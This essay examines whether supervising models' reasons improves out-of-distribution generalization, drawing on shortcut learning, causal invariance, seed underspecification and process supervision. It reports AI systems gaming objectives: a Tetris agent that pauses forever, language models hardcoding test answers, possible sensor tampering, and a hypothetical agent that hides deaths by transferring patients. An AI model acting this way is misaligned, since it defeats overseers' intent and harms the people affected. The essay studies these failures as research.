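# Do human-endorsed reasons make AI behavior generalize well?

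## The argument and its four premises

Machine-learning models often behave well on the kind of data they learned from and badly on other data. One long-standing proposal for preventing this is to supervise a model's reasons along with its outputs. Proponents expect a model that bases its outputs on evidence and considerations people accept as proper to keep behaving well when circumstances change. Researchers applied the idea early on to programs that classify text and images. Others have since extended it to language models that perform tasks on their own, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now explains the reasons behind its rules in a document it uses for training.

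### Training, testing and changed settings

Developers fit a model to a set of examples, called the training data, and then score it on test data that they didn't use for fitting. They usually make the two sets by splitting one collection at random, so the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. A good score therefore shows that the model has done more than memorize, but it shows little about how the model will perform on cases from another hospital or a later year. A difference between the situations a model was trained on and those where it is later used is called a distribution shift, and cases from the new situations are called out-of-distribution.

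A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, for example by labeling a scan as showing pneumonia or not. An agent, such as a program that plays a game or edits a company's code, takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it acts in next. Its behavior depends on its goals as well as on what it detects.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already learned from a lot of data and train it further on examples of the outputs they want. This changes the model's parameters so that similar outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a numerical score, called the reward, for its actions. Training then makes the actions that earned high reward more likely in similar situations.

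### Shortcuts

A rule is a shortcut if it works on the training data and on test data of the same kind but fails when the setting changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, contrast shortcuts with the rule people intended. Their simplest example is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of appearance.

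At least three rules would have classified the original pictures correctly: using shape, using position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules, though testing on shapes of random size would reveal pixel counting. People would use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks it as the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is "in the eye of the beholder". The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which scans the whole image with the same filters, could not have used the position shortcut.

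A model that takes a shortcut still generalizes, but not in the way people intended. Standard image networks, for example, label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, so they have carried something over from photographs to a very different kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as failures to generalize in the intended direction, which allows that a highly competent system can still be wrong.

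### What "reason" and "human-endorsed" mean

A model's "reason" can mean the evidence it used, the goal it pursued or the explanation it gave. Evidence is any property of the input that the output depends on, such as a shape's position in the star and moon pictures. Agents also have goals. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that, instead of learning to play Tetris, learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Such a program may read the board correctly, but the problem is its goal. Evidence and goal are both part of a model's operative reason, which is whatever in fact leads it to its output. Its stated reason is the explanation it gives in words, and a language model can produce a fluent one that has little to do with the operative reason.

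The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes a related distinction between normative reasons, which favor an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. An operative reason is roughly the machine counterpart of a motivating reason. A human-endorsed reason is one that the people judging the model consider a good basis for its output, though they can be mistaken.

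*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) retells a medical case that shows what endorsement adds to correctness. A model meant to help prioritize care for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. Asthmatic patients in the records did return less often, because hospitals had given them better care from the start. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a hospital that followed the model might have given asthmatic patients lower priority, withdrawing the care that had reduced their risk. The model's predictions matched the data, but no doctor would have endorsed the reason behind them.

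In that case the experts saw something the data didn't show, but experts can also be wrong. Ross and colleagues warn that human annotations may be imprecise, and that sometimes nobody knows the right reasons in advance. Geirhos and colleagues add that matching the human rule is not always the aim. In medicine, for example, developers may want a model that does better than people.

People also disagree with one another on moral questions. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) count moral pluralism among the main obstacles to testing whether language models respond to the right considerations. Some considerations are easy to judge as relevant or irrelevant. The UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, gives the examples that lying to a spouse becomes acceptable when it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference to whether a lie is wrong. Other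 norms vary between cultures, and Haas and colleagues suggest that tests may need to be culturally specific. On these questions, anyone who calls a reason "human-endorsed" needs to specify which humans endorse it.

### The premises and the conclusion

The case for supervising reasons needs four premises.

1. **Several rules fit the training data.** This condition is called underspecification: training does not settle which of the rules the model learns. Evidence against the premise would be repeated training runs that always arrive at the same rule, or proof that all the rules that fit also agree in new settings. Supervision of reasons would then have nothing to decide.
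2. **Human-endorsed evidence stays reliable when the setting changes.** A model can only carry over what it learned if the features it relies on are still there after the shift. The premise would suffer if, in data from real changes of setting, models restricted to expert-chosen evidence lost as much accuracy as models free to use everything.
3. **Supervising reasons changes the operative reasons.** Ross and colleagues put the matter as a conditional: *if* explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then constraining the explanations should change what it does. A model that passes every inspection of its explanations, yet whose outputs still flip when someone alters only the shortcut, would count against this.
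4. **What holds for classifiers holds for agents.** The damaging finding here is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Such an agent may use all the right evidence.

The conclusion is that training a model on human-endorsed reasons makes it behave well in situations outside its training.

Two definitions in the literature build in premise 2. Ross and colleagues count a model as right for the right reasons only if its rules both generalize well and conform to experts' knowledge. In the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, a rule counts as intended only if it works out-of-distribution. Under either definition, a model with the right reasons must generalize, so no experiment could show otherwise. The premise is testable only if "human-endorsed" means only that people accept the basis of the output.

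The consequences also differ depending on which premise is false. If premise 1 is false, supervising reasons is wasted effort. If premise 2 is false, the method can do harm, because it makes the model rely on evidence that will stop working. If premise 3 is false, the problem is harder to notice, because developers would see acceptable explanations and trust a model whose underlying reasoning had not changed. If premise 4 is false, the findings on classifiers could all be correct and still offer little guidance about agents.

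The evidence needed to test the conclusion depends on how strong the conclusion is. The strong form is that the right reasons are enough to produce good behavior. One well-documented model that acts on those reasons and still behaves badly would refute it. The weak form is that the right reasons make good behavior more likely. Testing it requires comparing two models in settings new to both, and the models should be as similar as possible except in whether their training covered reasons.

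### Who has held it

The classifier version of the argument predates modern deep learning. Ross and colleagues trace it to work from 2007 onward on "annotator rationales", in which people labeled examples and also gave reasons for the labels. In 2017 they introduced an explanation penalty, a term in the training objective that raises the loss when a network relies on inputs people marked as irrelevant. They reported much better generalization when conditions changed between training and test.

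In 2022 Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant, made a fuller case for extending the idea to powerful systems. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimize a whole system for its final results. At the other, they break a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step. For example, someone wondering whether to take iron supplements might clarify the question, search for papers, discard those that are not randomized trials or that studied very different people, and combine what remains. People already trust much engineering on this basis. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by when they built the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because they understood its plan and its parts.

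Ought offers two arguments for process supervision. First, outcome data for long-range forecasts or policy decisions are expensive or impossible to collect, so there is little to train on. Second, where an outcome measure does exist, it is a proxy for what people want and cannot fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. A capable enough system under pressure to score well will tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that is easier. Ought calls process supervision "safety by construction" in a heading, but makes a weaker claim in the text below it. There, Ought says that developers who understand the role of every component "may be able to avoid this failure mode", and that they may never eliminate optimization for outcomes entirely. The case also depends on splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, which Ought calls the fundamental problem.

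Ought's essay also contains a warning for premise 3, which is that a component may not do what its label suggests. MuZero, which plays Go and chess at expert level, has a part that looks like a model of the world. But training tuned all of MuZero's parts together for reward, so that part may not represent the world in a way people can interpret.

Process supervision is convenient to test in mathematics because people can check each line of a solution. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two models that grade solutions, one trained on feedback about every step and one on feedback about the final answer. The step-trained grader was better at picking out solutions with correct answers, and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. OpenAI also saw a safety benefit, because the method trains reasoning "endorsed by humans", but said it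 did not know how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. That caution was warranted, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also partly rewards sound steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had made this point and expected the two kinds of feedback to diverge more in other fields. Both studies also supervised steps that the model wrote out. These are stated reasons, and they support premise 3 only to the extent that the written steps produce the answer.

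In 2022, Ought considered it an open question whether process or outcomes would dominate. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks relies solely on outcome rewards.

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it. A trained agent therefore need not aim at reward, though many people infer that it will because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward signal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins when the reward comes, so those computations grow stronger. Computations about the button grow stronger only if they were already helping to produce the action.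 If Turner is right, two agents that earn the same rewards for the same actions can finish training with different goals, depending on which computations were active in each when the reward came.

This gives a mechanism for premise 3, though Turner reached it by reasoning about how training works. It also extends premise 1 to agents. Turner imagines an agent that is rewarded only for reaching a goal, which happens to be the only red object around. Training then selects for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as for reaching the goal.

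Turner restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly from reward. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner conceded in 2025 that a language model's earlier training on text could give it thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. Language models often exploit flaws in their tests, but Turner argues in a later essay that they nearly always do so by finding an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the expected answers, and that this differs from seeking reward for its own sake.

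Anthropic applied this idea in training Claude, a widely used AI model. Claude's earlier constitution, which set out how it should behave, was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, announced a replacement that explains why the company wants each kind of behavior, so that the model can apply broad principles to situations no rule covers. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that good judgment combined with a few well-understood rules "tends to generalize better" than unexplained constraints. In their example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good, might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. The rule is consistent with several motives, just as the star pictures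 are consistent with several rules, and an explanation is meant to show the model which motive is right.

Anthropic makes only the weak claim that explanations make good values "more likely", and it keeps absolute prohibitions for some high-stakes cases, where predictability matters more than judgment. Askell and Carlsmith trace most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of the wisdom to turn values and knowledge into good actions, so a model with admirable reasons could still act badly out of ignorance. Anthropic has since published supporting experiments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on refusals alone cut a model's rate of misaligned choices from 22% to 15%, while training on refusals that included ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%.

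In the *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. They consider evidence of competence critical for predicting how a model will behave, but the main difficulty in getting it is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding. Most existing tests would not detect such imitation. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, found that the vast majority rely on ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features, and that evaluations put too much weight on whether the verdict is right and too little on the reasoning behind it.

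## What theory says about relying on stable evidence

The best theoretical support for premise 2, the claim that human-endorsed evidence stays reliable, applies to evidence that causes the outcome being predicted. Smoking causes lung cancer whether a town has few smokers or many. Yellow fingers also predict lung cancer, but if smokers started wearing gloves, a model that relied on finger color would fail, while one that relied on smoking would still work.

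### The minimax theorem

Researchers make the idea precise by describing a system with a structural causal model. In the model, each variable has a mechanism, a rule that produces its value from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables, for instance by fixing the value of one, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Putting gloves on smokers is an intervention on visible finger color.

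Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate the main theorem. Y is the target, X stands for the observed features, f_θ is a predictor with parameters θ, and ℓ is a loss that measures how wrong a prediction is. Q ranges over all the data distributions that interventions on the features could produce. Then:

θ_causal = argmin over θ of sup over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

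For any θ, the part from "sup" onward is the average loss under the most damaging intervention. The parameters that minimize this worst-case loss are the causal ones, which predict Y from its direct causes. Statisticians call this a minimax solution. In a new domain, the causal predictor's loss cannot exceed the lowest worst-case loss that any predictor could achieve.

If a linear predictor gives weight to a feature that does not cause Y, an intervention can push that feature to an extreme value without changing Y, and the prediction can then be wrong by any amount. A predictor that uses only causes avoids this problem because Y changes with its causes. Its error comes from the noise in Y, which interventions on the features do not affect. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, showed that a single intervention in the possible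 set is enough to make the causal function a minimax solution, provided it breaks every link between the features and the hidden influences on Y.

Nastl and Hardt's version of the theorem makes three assumptions. First, the features include all the direct causes of the target, Y, so an unmeasured factor that affects both a feature and Y would violate this assumption. Second, the mechanism that produces Y is the same in the new domain. Third, interventions on the features may be arbitrarily large. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that real data often meet its assumptions, because in all 16 prediction tasks they tried, models that used every feature did better in new domains than models that used only causes.

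No amount of training data can confirm that the mechanism will stay the same. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved an earlier version of the theorem for any set of features whose relation to the target is constant across tasks. They point out that researchers can test whether the relation is constant across the training tasks, but not whether it will hold in the next one. They believe that nobody can say anything nontrivial about unseen domains without an assumption of this type. The case for supervising reasons relies on human judgment to supply this assumption, since people who endorse a piece of evidence are in effect vouching that its relation to the target will last.

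But people also endorse evidence that isn't a cause. A doctor who diagnoses skin cancer looks at symptoms, which are effects of the disease, and the theorem offers no guarantee for effects. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works through this case for a model moved to patients with different skin tones. Some symptoms may look different in the new patients, and a model that relies on them will do worse. But a model that ignores all symptoms because they aren't causes also loses any that are stable and informative. Using every stable feature isn't always best either, since *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) reports that the full stable set does not always minimize worst-case loss.

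### What stability costs

A small example shows what the causal predictor gains and what it gives up. Let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ an effect of Y:

Y = X₁ + e

X₂ = sY + n

X₁ and the noise terms e and n are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number s sets how strongly X₂ reflects Y. It equals 1 in training and may differ in the new setting.

The stable predictor uses only X₁ and guesses that Y = X₁. Its error is e, so its mean squared error is 1 whatever the value of s. Using X₂ as well gives a better guess on the training data. There, X₂ − X₁ equals e + n, and because e and n have the same variance, the best linear estimate of e is (e + n)/2. Adding this estimate to X₁ gives (X₁ + X₂)/2, the best linear predictor on the training data. Its error is (e − n)/2, and its mean squared error is 0.5.

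After the shift, the error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 becomes ((1 − s)X₁ + (2 − s)e − n)/2. The three terms are independent, so the mean squared error is ((1 − s)² + (2 − s)² + 1)/4. The table compares this error with those of the stable predictor, a compromise that gives X₂ less weight, and the best linear predictor built with knowledge of the new value of s.

| s in the new setting | X₁ alone | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | (3X₁ + X₂)/4 | Best for that s |
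|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.88 | 0.5 |

As s falls from 1, the stable predictor, which uses X₁ alone, has lower error than (X₁ + X₂)/2 only once s is below about 0.38. X₂ can therefore lose more than half of its connection to Y before including it makes predictions worse. Relying on X₁ alone adds 0.5 to the error when conditions resemble training, but it protects against large shifts in which the link between X₂ and Y nearly disappears or reverses.

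Whether this protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much settings differ. If s varies between settings with mean 1 and variance v, the average error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is 0.5 + v/2, so the stable predictor does better on average only when v exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyzed a model with the same structure and compared the stable predictor with one fitted to pooled data from all the training tasks. The stable predictor has the lower average error when the strength of the link averages zero across tasks. Otherwise, it has the lower average error only when the strength varies enough between tasks.

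Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, raise the same objection to the worst-case standard. Real perturbations are "seldom arbitrarily large", they write, and complete protection makes predictions worse on data that have shifted little. Their method gives partial protection and requires an extra variable, the anchor, which records a source of variety in the training data, such as location or experimental batch. The method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor can account for and a remainder, and multiplies the penalty on the anchor's part by γ. At γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. Larger values push the predictor to do equally well across locations or batches, and under some further conditions it approaches the causal predictor. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes the method as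 insurance against perturbations up to a certain size, with γ expressing that size as a multiple of the variation seen in training.

The predictor (3X₁ + X₂)/4 in the table is a similar compromise. Compared with the predictor that does best in training, its error is 0.13 higher in training and 1.6 lower at s = −1. The risk is misjudging the size of the shift. Christiansen and colleagues proved that a minimax predictor designed for a set of shifts has a worst-case error no higher than the causal function's, as long as the real shifts belong to that set. If other shifts occur, it can do worse than the causal function.

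At s = −1, X₂ is as informative as it was in training, but high values now predict low values of Y. Learning this requires data from the new setting, though a few labeled cases could be enough. Kostin and colleagues asked how many labeled cases it takes to pick the best of several candidate predictors, each trained on the old data with a different set of features. The number is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between the candidates' errors in the new setting, and no algorithm can reliably do with many fewer. Large shifts produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large. Kostin and colleagues also explain why ordinary training often beats methods that search for stable features. The training domains usually don't reveal which features are stable, and the stable ones may predict too little by themselves.

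### Why training uses shortcuts it does not need

In the worked example, X₂ improves training accuracy because it carries information that X₁ lacks. Many shortcuts add no such information. A cow's shape is enough to identify it, yet image classifiers also rely on the grass behind it. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) tries to explain this using tasks that ought to be easy, because the stable features determine the label without error and have the same distribution in every domain. The shortcut takes only two values in training and, within each class, is unrelated to the stable features.

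In one task, a classifier had to separate images of the first five handwritten digits from images of the other five. Each image came with an extra number, standing in for a background color, that matched the class in some of the training cases and none of the test cases. The more often the number matched the class in training, the worse the classifier did in testing, although it could have classified the images just as well without the number.

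The first of two explanations, geometric skew, applies to the max-margin classifier, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap. This is the same as finding the smallest weights that still place every training point a fixed distance on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that larger sets of images take larger weights to separate, probably because they contain more unusual cases. The shortcut points to the right class for most of the training images and to the wrong class for the rest. Without the shortcut, a classifier needs weights large enough to separate the whole set by the stable features. If it uses the shortcut for the majority, it needs the stable features only for the minority. This combination takes smaller weights, so the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut.

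The theorem bounds the weight given to the shortcut. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority using stable features, divided by the size needed to separate the whole set with those features. If the shortcut has value +1 or −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. For example, the weight is at least 0.6 when r is 0.04, and at most about 0.05 when r is 0.95. When the weight is close to 1, reversing the shortcut changes an image's margin from about 1 to about −1, so the image is misclassified.

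Statistical skew, the other explanation, arises because training stops after a limited time. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. At the start, all examples count about equally, so if the shortcut agrees with the class in a fraction p of them, the first steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later steps counteract this, but they are smaller because the loss is already small. In data without geometric skew, the shortcut's influence relative to that of the stable features shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so squaring the training time halves it.

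To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images. They added a shortcut that matched the class in one copy and contradicted it in the other, so it carried no information overall. Then they duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced one, for both digits and small color photographs.

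Some shortcuts are also hard for people to notice. In another experiment, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test pictures were greenish, a standard image network lost about 20% accuracy or more. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the loss to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two color channels. People can't see this component when they look at the pictures, so an annotator asked to mark irrelevant evidence would not have found it.

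These findings suggest that supervising reasons could help, because training can lead a model to rely on other evidence even when the good evidence in the data is sufficient, but they don't show that it does help. The two theorems cover linear classifiers on easy tasks, where the researchers also proved that reliance on the shortcut disappears once both skews are gone. For deep networks on harder tasks, they expect further causes of shortcut reliance and question whether one remedy can address them all.

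### Right inputs, wrong function

A model can use the right inputs and still be wrong about what they imply. Suppose that in the worked example X₁ stayed between −2 and 2 during training, and that Y rises with X₁ up to 2 and then levels off. A model that learned Y = X₁ uses only the cause, and its rule is correct for every training case. If X₁ is 5 in the new setting, the model predicts 5 where the true average is 2, and its mean squared error rises from 1 to 10.

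Without further assumptions, this problem has no solution. Christiansen and colleagues considered the case in which the true function may be any continuous function and some new inputs lie outside the training range. For any predictor and any amount of error, some causal model fits the training distribution perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case error exceed the lowest achievable by at least that amount. This holds even if the training data determine the causal function exactly everywhere inside the range.

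Limiting how steep the function can be restores a weaker guarantee. Suppose the function changes by at most K per unit of input, and the new inputs lie at most a distance δ from the training range. If the predictor matches the causal function inside that range and all the interventions break the links to hidden influences, the excess worst-case error is at most 4δ²K², so doubling δ quadruples the bound.

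The gap is easy to miss in the earlier theory because Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assumed linear relations, and a straight line that is correct over one range is correct everywhere. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) state explicitly that, for classifiers, the training domains must together cover the whole range of the causal factors, though how often each value occurs may change. They note that neural networks trained by gradient descent approximate many nonlinear functions poorly outside the range of their training data. Developers can widen that range with altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated or recolored images, but they have to know which alterations leave the correct answer unchanged.

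For premise 2, this means people would have to endorse how the evidence bears on the answer as well as which evidence the model uses, including in cases unlike any in the training data. An explanation penalty like the one Ross and colleagues proposed would not penalize the model that learned Y = X₁, and someone who checked only which evidence it used would approve.

### What robustness requires of an agent

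Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reason in the opposite direction. They start with an agent that already copes with a wide range of changes and conclude that it must have learned at least an approximate causal model of its environment.

The agent in their theorems observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The changes are interventions, such as fixing a variable or shifting it by a set amount, and random mixtures of these. The agent is also told which change has occurred. This makes the conclusion stronger, because an agent that had to work out the change for itself would need at least the same knowledge.

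If the agent decides optimally under all such changes, one can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility from its decisions alone. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments in which some variable happens to have no effect on expected utility. If the agent has a small regret δ, the reconstructed model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links.

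*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must account for whatever influences the outcome, whatever influences those influences, and so on. In the proof, an experimenter mixes interventions in different proportions to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. At that point the two decisions have equal expected utility, which gives an equation for the environment's unknown probabilities. Enough such equations determine the causal model. Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting on anyone, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

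The original theorems apply only to decisions that do not change any part of the environment that affects the utility, such as diagnoses. This excludes most of what people want agents for. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings. A more serious limit is that the theorems require the agent to be robust to changes in all the environment's variables. An agent that copes with fewer kinds of change may have learned less. The theorems also do not imply that training will produce a causal model. Records of two variables are generally not enough to determine which one causes the other. Richens and Everitt conclude that when the training data leave such questions open, an agent can learn neither the causal model nor the robust behavior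 that depends on it.

A causal model also doesn't give an agent good goals. Regret measures success by a utility function that the theorems take as given, and Richens and Everitt do not consider changes to that function. An agent that successfully pursues a harmful objective through every change has low regret by that objective, so it too must have learned a causal model. Moreover, the reconstructed model covers only the variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly. If patients' comfort doesn't affect a medical agent's objective, the agent could be perfectly robust without having learned what makes patients comfortable.

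Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decisions for any objective defined over its variables. Imagine two programs that manage a hospital's transfers, with identical models of illness and treatment. One program's goal is to reduce deaths. The other's is to reduce the deaths recorded at its own hospital, which the shared model implies it can do by sending dying patients elsewhere. Both programs could adapt to new wards, diseases and treatments, and the second would still send dying patients away in every new setting.

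## Models that match in training and differ afterwards

The simplest test of premise 1, that several rules fit the training data, is to train the same model more than once. A network usually starts with some random weights and sees its examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. If the data determined which rule a model learns, copies trained with different seeds would behave alike in new settings as well as familiar ones.

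### Retraining the same model

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made this into a general procedure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They retrained a model several times with small changes, often only to the seed, and confirmed that all the copies scored about equally on ordinary test data. Then they gave the copies stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on. The spread of the results matters more than the average. If a shortcut improves accuracy in training, as X₂ did in the worked example above, every copy should adopt it and fail in the same way. If some copies fail and others don't, the training data didn't determine whether a model would adopt the shortcut.

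This can happen even in a model with two unknowns. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts determine only that difference. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value for D.

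In one real application, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 copies of a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records up to 48 hours ahead, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The copies scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the ordinary test set. Hospitals test most patients' blood in a morning routine and test closely watched patients at other hours too. The timing of a test is therefore related to a patient's risk, but it mostly reflects the hospital's routine, which may differ elsewhere. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that aren't needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread out. Two copies that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but the changes were mostly for different patients or at different times from one copy to the other.

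This is close to the situation that supporters of supervising reasons have in mind. Doctors could say that they would not endorse the time of day as evidence, and some copies of the model relied on it much more than others. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without it did equally well on ordinary test data.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out who a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences in which the wording settles the answer, but a model could also guess from the pronoun's gender and the occupation mentioned. They measured how closely each version's preferences followed the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a version could do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

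McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a wider spread. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On familiar kinds of sentences, accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%. But it ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs where the second sentence rearranges the words of the first and is not implied by it, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

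All the copies shared some failures. None got more than 4% right on passive sentences, where they accepted that "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor". The training data and the network's design thus led every run to the same mistake on passives, but did not determine how a run would handle other sentence types. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies that used grammar and those that mainly matched words lie in separate regions of low training loss. They appear to be distinct solutions rather than earlier and later stages of the same one.

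### Newer models and broader data

Seeds also matter in systems more recent than BERT. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. Error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training and by 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. A developer who chose the copy with the lowest error on the familiar recordings would have picked the one with the highest error on Common Voice. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe as a side effect, and the size of that effect varies between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, could have a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

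Training can also produce some properties of a model consistently while others vary by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs, with different random seeds, that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, at similar length. But accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any change to the data or training method that the researchers tried.

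Larger models and more data may remove some of these differences. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word. After an earlier period of divergence, the larger models grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. But agreement was slower and less reliable for rare words, and models that agree on most text may still differ on unusual input.

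In the speech experiment, doubling the training data and making it more varied also helped. The seed affected fairness measures more than a deliberate design change did in 23 of 30 comparisons with the smaller set, but in only 6 with the larger one. Quantity alone does not explain the improvement, because an earlier increase from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings had made the differences between seeds larger.

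A model can also fail to learn the right rule even when its training covers every kind of problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on simple logic puzzles, each a list of facts and if-then rules with a statement to prove. They constructed a setting of BERT's weights that solves such puzzles perfectly. They then generated puzzles in two ways, both of which could produce any puzzle in the class but with different frequencies. After training on puzzles made the first way, BERT solved 95.5% of the hardest ones of that kind but only 57.3% of the hardest made the second way, where guessing would get about half. Training on both kinds didn't fix the problem, because accuracy on the hardest puzzles fell to 55.2% after a slight change to the second method. BERT had learned statistical clues. One such clue is the number of if-then rules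 in a puzzle, since a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules.

### Counting or nesting

Retraining shows that models differ, but it doesn't show which rule each one follows or whether anyone could have known this before the setting changed. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid.

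Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule requires o(n) = c(n), and the nesting rule adds o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

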